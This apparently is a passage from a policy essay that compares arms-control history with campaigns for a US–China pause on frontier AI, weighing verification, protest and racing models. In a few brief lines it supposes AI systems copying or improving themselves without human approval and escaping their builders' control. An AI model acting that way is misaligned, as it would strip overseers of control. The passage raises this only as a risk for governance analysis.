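The United States and the Soviet Union once accepted a complete ban on biological weapons without any inspections. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced these weapons and limited American work on them to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

Scientists had helped build the case against the weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, learned about the American programme in 1963 while working for the government's arms control agency. He concluded that the United States was helping to develop a cheap weapon that poorer countries could later use against it. In 1967 he and his colleagues organised a petition on chemical and biological weapons signed by about 5,000 scientists. After Nixon's election, Meselson argued his case to Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague who had become national security adviser. The president's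 scientific advisers also recommended giving up the weapons.

Public anger helped put the subject on the agenda. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve agent trial, and Congress began asking questions. But Nixon gave up little, because the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its generals could not reliably control or predict the effects of a disease. As with landmines, the weapon's low military value made a unilateral demand easier to win.

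Nixon's decision helped make a treaty possible. Britain had already proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, and in 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that it cover chemical weapons as well. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

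The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme instead of ending it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons and that the country needed to catch up with Western biology. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines as a cover for weapons work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

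In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Meselson considered this explanation plausible until he could investigate in Russia. His team reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that at least 66 people had died and that the victims had lived or worked downwind of the plant. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, had already described the Soviet biological weapons programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin had admitted in 1992 that it existed.

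The same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, just as the same chips can run AI services for customers or train a forbidden model. A satellite photograph of the building would not show which was happening inside. Negotiators tried from 1995 to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching determined cheats.

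Soviet cheating was dangerous, but it did not give Moscow control over the United States, which still had nuclear weapons. If a secret AI project could produce a decisive military advantage, the country that kept its promise might have no comparable protection. Nixon's renunciation was probably the right decision, but an AI agreement would need much better verification than this convention has.

### What people in China can press for

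Soviet biologists' experience also shows why scientists on the two sides of an agreement may have unequal influence. Meselson could criticise his government publicly and keep his post, but Soviet scientists who objected to their country's programme had no safe way to expose it.

Chinese citizens today could not openly build a national movement for an AI pause. Demonstrators need police permission, which they rarely get for a political cause, and officials prevent people from organising public anger into a lasting campaign. Officials do sometimes respond to that anger. In July 2013 hundreds of people marched against a planned uranium-processing plant in Jiangmen, in southern China, and the city cancelled it within days. In November 2022 people in many cities protested against Covid lockdowns. The government ended most of the restrictions the next month, although it also faced economic problems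 and a virus it could no longer contain.

The Chinese public may be less angry about AI than the American public. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population, and censorship affects what people hear about AI's dangers. Even allowing for both, the gap is large enough to suggest that repression only partly explains why China has no visible movement for a pause.

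Chinese scientists have more room to speak, especially when their concerns match official policy. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a winner of computer science's highest award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, met Western scientists in Beijing. Together they called for limits on AI, including a rule that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Such meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences, whose Soviet participants had access to officials whom protesters could not reach.

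A scientist in China who discovered a secret training project would be in a much weaker position. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about what became the Covid pandemic. Whistleblower programmes like those Baker and his colleagues propose would probably work less well in China than in the United States, so inspectors there would have to rely more on chips and equipment.

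Chinese officials have shown interest in safety rules. A Communist Party resolution of July 2024 called for a system to oversee AI safety. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the social-media account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) proposed that the United States and China define serious risks together and agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to. The account is linked to China's state broadcaster, so its proposals are unlikely to displease the government. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, argues that talks between the two countries should turn to what developers must do before releasing a system.

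No senior Chinese official is publicly known to have proposed a cap on training or a pause in frontier development. In August 2025 the government set a target of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027. The government's calls for human control of AI could support a future limit, but they are just as compatible with building more capable AI under firm state supervision.

A pause might also look unfair to China, because it would preserve the American lead. Gan models a version of this problem in which the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half. The follower then gains less from cooperating and has more reason to cheat, so cooperation lasts only until month 10.8. American negotiators might have to offer China something in return, such as access to the benefits of existing models, but that would be difficult while the United States is tightening its chip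 controls.

American campaigners therefore cannot expect help from a similar movement in China. As in the payoff example, pressure on one government can still help if the other is worried enough about losing control of AI to prefer a joint halt. Chinese observers follow American politics below the federal level. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could develop rules and build trust before the federal government was ready. California cannot make a treaty with China, but its rules could give negotiators working examples of incident reports and audits.

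### Would restraint hand China the lead?

If the United States paused alone for long enough, it would probably lose its lead over China. Bessent says American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. Amodei puts that lead at only 6 to 12 months. In Gan's example, a leader that stops for more than a year loses its lead.

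Some slower forms of unilateral restraint could increase the danger. Using deliberately pessimistic assumptions, Gan estimates an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race at full speed. If the follower keeps racing, the estimate rises to 97% when the leader caps its own monthly risk, and to 87% when the leader makes its researchers use older models. Both rules slow the leader most when AI is most capable, which gives the less careful follower time to catch up at the most dangerous stage. The rule on older models resembles the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose.

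But in the same model, a short unilateral pause works almost as well as a joint one. If the leader stopped for 12 months and spent the time on safety research, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. The leader would use up its whole lead, so it could not do this twice.

A joint pause avoids that disadvantage as long as both sides comply, because neither gains on the other. It can also last longer. A two-year pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to complete its AI could protect everyone from the other's system. If it could not, the chance would be 79%, barely lower than in a race. Gan's case for a long pause therefore depends heavily on what happens after the pause ends.

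One serious argument that opponents still have against a joint pause is that the United States would be more likely than China to keep its word. American employees, journalists and members of Congress could expose a violation by their own country, while Chinese officials could punish anyone who tried to do the same. The Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme running for more than 15 years under a treaty banning such weapons that both superpowers had signed. Critics of the 1980s disarmament protests similarly argued that the protests weakened only the side where people could protest.

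The other argument is that a five-year pause in training would give Chinese chipmakers time to catch up. Bessent believes they are probably many years behind. By the end of the pause, the United States might have lost its biggest advantage even if no one had broken the rules.

The answer to both is that a verified pause would rely on inspections rather than trust. Inspectors would count chips in both countries, and the United States could restart if they found a violation or if China refused them entry. Limits on new chips could also stop either side from using the pause to prepare for the next race, though China would resist a limit that kept it permanently behind. But nobody has yet shown that the inspections would work, so a joint pause signed today would have to rely on much the same kind of unverified promise as the Biological Weapons Convention.

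The two governments could build the inspection system before they agree on a pause, as Baker recommends. Meanwhile, the United States could protect its lead. In Gan's example, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly the aim of chip controls, lengthens it to only 13.3 months. Better protection against theft would give the United States more time to respond to a violation and would not need China's consent.

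## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The campaigns against nuclear tests and landmines ended in treaties that most members have kept, while no effort to restrain AI has yet produced a binding limit on frontier development. The table compares four disarmament campaigns with four current efforts on AI by which of the five steps, from attention to lasting compliance, each reached. A case counts as reaching a step even if something other than the campaign caused it.

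| Case | Main demand | Who mobilised | Could the rival's public? | Value to its holders | Can outsiders check? | Highest step | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | All powers stop all tests | Scientists, SANE, mothers | No, but some Soviet scientists had access to officials | High | Yes in the air, poorly underground | Lasting compliance with a partial ban | Since 1963 |
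| Freeze and European missiles | Both superpowers stop adding weapons; no new missiles in Europe | Towns, churches, peace groups | Only tiny, persecuted groups | High | Yes for missiles, with satellites and inspectors | Lasting compliance with a different treaty | 1987–2019 |
| Landmines | Each state gives up mines, whatever others do | Aid and human rights groups | Barely in Russia and China | Low when states wrote the ban | Mostly | Lasting compliance by most members | Since 1999, but five states left in 2025–26 |
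| Autonomous weapons | Ban some, restrict the rest | Human rights groups, researchers | Barely in Russia and China | High and rising | Poorly, because autonomy is software | Talks | Since 2014, without limits |
| AI company staff | Drop a military contract; later, help the whole industry slow down | Engineers, then executives | Yes at American rivals, not openly in China | Small for Maven, very high for frontier models | Only with access to the company | Decisions by single companies | Weeks for most pauses, under seven years for Google's weapons pledge |
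| Street campaigns | Pause frontier development | Activist groups, students, unions | Not openly in China | Very high | Data centres yes, training poorly | Attention | Since 2023 |
| Elections and local opposition | AI laws, limits on data centres | Voters, residents | Chinese residents sometimes, but they cannot vote leaders out | High for developers, low for many towns | Yes for buildings | Domestic decisions | Often six months to a year |
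| US–China talks | Warnings of accidents; campaigners want joint limits | Officials, some scientists | Only scientists with official tolerance | Very high | Chips partly, algorithms hardly | Talks, with a channel for incidents | Since 2024, with a long gap |

### Four conditions that might explain success

Some of these efforts may have got further because people could feel the harm, because the technology was worth little, because outsiders could check compliance, or because the campaign had allies inside government. Eight cases are too few to settle which of these conditions mattered, since four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, and half of the cases are still unfinished. But one clear exception can show that a condition is not necessary, or not sufficient.

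Harm that had already occurred helped the campaigns against nuclear tests and landmines, which could point to strontium-90 in milk and to people who had lost their legs. But the freeze campaign drew the largest crowds of all, against a war that had not happened. Fear can apparently replace injury when people can easily imagine the danger. Google's engineers had suffered no harm from Project Maven either, and they still ended the contract.

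The kind of harm a campaign opposes seems to affect what the campaign achieves. Governments tend to remove the harm people complain about and leave its source in place, as they did with nuclear fallout and could do with electricity bills. With landmines, the weapon itself caused the harm, so governments could not remove the harm and keep the weapon.

Harm from military AI may become easier to see. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that AI mistakes would kill people repeatedly "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". The campaign against autonomous weapons could then point to victims, which it cannot do now, but it would be too late for a preventive ban.

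The low value of what was given up best explains unilateral restraint. States gave up landmines, and Google gave up Project Maven, when they lost little by doing so. Poland and Finland wanted mines again once they feared Russia more. But the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed medium-range missiles they valued, because each got the other to do the same. It is very hard to get one side to give up something it values highly on its own, but it may still agree to do so in a trade.

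Only the value to the decision-maker matters. Amazon stood to gain a great deal from its planned data centre in Sunbury, Ohio, but the town's voters, who could block it, would have received little of the profit.

States have also signed agreements that nobody could verify, most clearly the Biological Weapons Convention. Verification matters more for whether rivals keep their agreements than for whether they sign them. They kept the ban on atmospheric tests, which outsiders could monitor, while the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons treaty for years. But seeing what a rival is doing does not stop it. The Soviet tests of 1961 were easy to detect, and the five departures from the landmine treaty were public. Developers have also kept building data centres, which are easy to find.

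All three successful treaties had supporters in government, such as Kennedy, the Canadian minister Lloyd Axworthy and Gorbachev. But allies help only if they belong to a government whose consent the agreement needs. In 2026 most countries wanted an instrument on autonomous weapons, but Russia could still weaken the mandate for one. The freeze campaign won over a majority of the House of Representatives but not the president, who conducts negotiations. The right allies are also easier to identify afterwards, since nobody in 1980 could have named Gorbachev as the one the campaign needed.

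The AI campaigns have allies of this limited kind. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote that Congress's top priority must be to restrain the leading AI companies, pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The same month, President Trump called AI "almost completely good", though he added that it needed watching.

### Estimates of how much protest mattered

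The table cannot show how much a campaign changed the odds of restraint. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, tried to estimate this for several technologies by subtracting each outcome's probability without protest from its probability with protest.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Particular emissions cuts in Britain, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
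| Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards the freeze campaign's position, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's exit from nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan's surrender of nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
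| Sweden's decision against nuclear weapons, 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

For example, if Reagan had a 30% chance of changing course without protest, the estimate implies that protest raised it to between 50% and 70%.

These figures are judgements because nobody can rerun the 1980s without a freeze campaign. Harrison did not calculate his ranges from data, although they look like statistical confidence intervals. He spent only a few hours on most of the cases and warned that he might have missed important factors. He also disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests.

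Harrison originally measured the effect of protest by subtracting the probability of the event without protest from 100%. He changed his definition after a reader pointed out that an event that happened was not necessarily certain to happen. If protest raised the chance of a treaty from 40% to 60%, its effect was 20 points, but the original method would have given 60.

The White House documents on the freeze support his view that protest affected Reagan's position more than it affected the treaties. But Reagan never accepted a freeze, so a change in Reagan's position is a vague outcome to estimate. His short account of the treaties also omits Gorbachev, whose decisions largely determined when the INF Treaty came. His estimates for the two outcomes that required international agreement, the nuclear treaties and the CFC limits, are among his lowest. This is consistent with the difficulty of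 influencing a foreign government, but the estimates reflect his own reading of the history, so they are not independent evidence of that difficulty.

In 1989, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov led a campaign against nuclear testing in Kazakhstan, then part of the Soviet Union. It is a rare case of a public movement inside the rival superpower. According to Harrison, the campaign forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, and the test site closed two years later. Gorbachev had loosened political control by 1989. Western campaigners could not have created that opening, but the Soviet public used it quickly.

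### Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

Harrison studied the crop campaign much more thoroughly, spending 70 to 80 hours on it and consulting six historians. The campaign resembles the AI case in some ways. Companies were competing for a genetically modified seed market that grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and governments wanted their own industries to do well.

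Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified crops rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. The crops had not caused any disaster, but the first shipments arrived in 1996, during the scare over mad cow disease, and scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep the following February. Neither the scare nor the cloning had anything to do with the crops' safety, but they made people more suspicious of the food industry and of genetic science, and campaigners were ready to use that suspicion.

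Several governments banned genetically modified crops that the European Union had already approved. Campaigners leafleted shoppers, and the British supermarket chain Iceland removed genetically modified ingredients in March 1998. Other large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. That June, five countries refused to approve any more crops, which was enough to stop new approvals across the Union. Some activists destroyed crops, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

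The approval system gave the campaigners a large advantage. A company could not sell a new crop in Europe without permission, so a few reluctant governments could stop it by withholding their votes. AI developers generally need no permission to train a model. Development continues when a minority blocks an AI bill in the US Senate, or when Russia uses its veto in the talks on autonomous weapons.

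Europe could also halt without America doing the same. Shoppers saw little benefit in the new crops, and European countries could still import them, mostly as animal feed. European farmers might lose some sales if American farmers became more productive, but Europe's security was not at stake. By contrast, a government that stops developing AI alone may fear falling under its rival's power.

The European Union's halt on approving genetically modified products had little effect on how much farmers elsewhere grew genetically modified crops. In 2018 European farmers planted only about 100,000 hectares of them, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003, and its panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had broken trade rules. By then the European Union had begun approving products again, but most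 of its farmers never took up the crops.

Harrison thought that similar protests were unlikely to win an AI pause soon, mainly because the protesters lacked allies like the Green parties in European governments in the late 1990s. He was more encouraged by how little AI companies then spent on lobbying. Both conditions have since changed. Dozens of candidates who won seats in Congress in 2026 had backed a moratorium on data centres, and the AI industry had become a major source of campaign money.

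### Technologies that people left alone

Protest is only one reason people leave a promising technology undeveloped. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, lists dozens of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

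This history is evidence against the idea that someone always builds whatever is useful. It is weaker evidence that campaigning works, because Maas attributes many of the decisions to cost, rivalry between officials or doubts about whether the technology would work. Treaties, public opinion or concern about risk seem to have been decisive in only a few. He also notes that unilateral restraint was easier when a project needed years of work before it produced anything profitable, or when a single institution controlled it. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each model while they develop the next, and several of them compete. Public aversion to a technology also made restraint easier, and aversion to AI has grown since he wrote.

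Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts studied three technologies as possible cases of people resisting a large temptation. They were geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate), nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which doctors infect volunteers to test a vaccine. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from these studies. Reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much, yet opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research.

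Much of this restraint came from professional norms backed by regulation. A drug company that infected volunteers without approval would face penalties and lose its standing with doctors. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely thank them for approving something useful.

But norms in a small research community can change quickly. In the two years after the respected climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a 2006 paper on reflecting sunlight, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold. A taboo like the earlier one on this research would be harder to establish in AI, where many people have already built careers.

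Korzekwa's main doubt is whether anyone in these cases had a strong incentive to proceed. An oil company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. AI developers can charge their users, so they have a much stronger reason to continue. He also points out that opponents of nuclear power could reduce the danger by stopping some of the plants from being built. Slowing most AI developers would not be enough if a single system could endanger everyone.

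The nuclear studies suggest that restrictions on using a technology can also slow its development. Builders usually cut costs as they gain experience, but the cost of nuclear plants in the United States and France started rising around 1970. With fewer new plants to build, they had fewer chances to learn. Limits on releasing AI models might have less effect on development, because companies can use unreleased models in their own research.

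### Why successful cases can mislead

Harrison looked for technologies that people had restrained, possibly with the help of protest. AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted or delayed. Collections like these help us learn how restraint can happen, but they cannot show how often protest works.

Suppose 100 campaigns try to stop a technology, and 80 of them can point to a felt harm. Eight of those 80 succeed, as do 2 of the other 20, so the success rate is 10% with or without a felt harm. Someone who studied only the ten successes would find a felt harm in 80% of them and might conclude that it explained their success. They would need to count the failures as well to see that the success rates were the same.

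Maas identifies a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that states built and mostly forget those that were only planned. In hindsight, an abandoned technology can also look as though it would never have worked. The two biases affect different questions, so they do not cancel out. Forgetting unbuilt technologies makes restraint look rarer than it was, while studying only successful campaigns can make protest look more effective than it was.

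The disarmament campaigns in the table are not a random sample either, because historians write about campaigns that were large or were followed by treaties. The study that used rain to measure the effect of Tea Party rallies is stronger evidence about protest in general, because it included places where few people turned up. Nobody has found a similar source of chance variation that would separate the effect of protest from the other causes of an arms treaty.

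### Is AI harder to restrain than earlier weapons?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is worse placed for coordinated restraint than chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on all eight dimensions he considers. The paper is preliminary, and he discloses that he wrote it with help from AI. The last column of the table shows whether the cases support his claims.

| Dimension | Earlier weapons, according to Dasdan | AI, according to Dasdan | Comparison with the cases |
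|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited to high, military only | Extreme, military and economic | Holds |
| Separating civilian from military use | Possible to some degree | Impossible | Holds, but biology is nearly as difficult |
| Verification | Observable | Unobservable | Exaggerated for both |
| Cost to reputation | High | Low | Partly holds, but is changing |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate to very high | Low | Wrong for frontier models |
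| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None | Mostly holds |
| Time available | Decades | Years | Holds, but treaties can be quick |
| Economic and military motives | Military only | Both | Holds, but repeats earlier rows |

Dasdan's eight dimensions overlap, so they are not eight separate pieces of evidence. Dasdan counts strategic value, the overlap of civilian and military uses, and the combination of economic and military motives separately, but all three largely describe the fact that one technology makes money and strengthens armies. That is a serious obstacle, and none of the four disarmament campaigns faced it to the same degree.

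The overlap between civilian and military AI also matters less for a pause than for a ban on military AI. Inspectors enforcing a ban would have to know what each model was for. A pause in frontier training would stop civilian and military projects alike, so inspectors would only need to tell training from ordinary use, which is still difficult. Stopping commercial projects would also make a pause more expensive than a ban.

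On verification, Dasdan classifies biological weapons as observable because they need facilities, but the Soviet facilities passed as civilian ones. He classifies AI as unobservable because it is software, although frontier training needs thousands of chips and enormous amounts of electricity. He replies that a country could claim it was using the electricity for other computing. That is a good objection to relying on satellite monitoring alone, but a weaker one to on-site inspections.

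Low barriers to entry did not prevent the landmine treaty, and the barriers to developing frontier AI are not low. Dasdan puts the cost of development at hundreds of millions of dollars, and by 2026 single data-centre projects cost billions. The barriers are much lower for copying what the best models could do a few years earlier, so his concern about low barriers applies mainly to a long pause.

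Existing models could do some of what new ones would do, but they would not give a state the lead it wants over a rival. The test ban was easier in this respect because both superpowers could keep developing warheads through underground tests.

Dasdan's view of reputation fits most governments and companies, which still take pride in leading in AI. It fits the American public less well, since most Americans think AI is developing too quickly. His table records only stigma for nuclear weapons, but he also writes that they brought "mixed stigma and prestige", which weakens his comparison.

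He estimates the time available by counting the years between the appearance of a weapon and a treaty, such as 1925 to 1993 for chemical weapons. That measures how long governments took, and they might have acted sooner, as they did on landmines once Canada proposed a treaty. Still, AI has advanced much faster than the talks on autonomous weapons.

As further evidence, Dasdan cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This shows how quickly armies at war adopt a useful weapon. But Russia and Ukraine had not agreed to limit drones, so the war did not test whether such an agreement could hold.

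### What favours restraint in AI

Only a few companies develop frontier models, nearly all in the United States or China, so an agreement could begin with two governments. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams are also more cautious when there are fewer of them. This advantage may shrink. Dasdan points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in early 2025 came close to the leading models with far less computing power.

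Those developers depend on an even smaller group of chip suppliers. Almost any country could make a landmine, so no landmine treaty could have relied on three companies to stop production. Controlling chips would work best at the start of a pause, before algorithms improved and other countries built their own supply.

The winner of an AI race might also lose control of what it had built. Dasdan himself argues that racing could leave even the victor worse off in this way. Yet he also claims that racing is each side's better choice whatever the other does. If winning alone would leave a side worse off than joint restraint, that claim is wrong and the race becomes an assurance game.

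Dasdan could answer that governments do not believe in the danger, and he concedes that they may ignore it. If so, the obstacle is partly their beliefs, which evidence and campaigning can change. It was much harder to persuade governments that a missile had no military value. Another way to make winning less attractive is the "windfall clause", a proposal that AI developers promise in advance to share any exceptional profits widely. It would reduce the commercial reward for winning but not the military advantage.

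He doubts that anyone can prove the danger before a catastrophe, and by then it would be too late. The breach of Hugging Face was far short of a catastrophe, but it still led OpenAI to stop some of its training for several weeks. Neither the US nor the Chinese government is known to have slowed development because of it.
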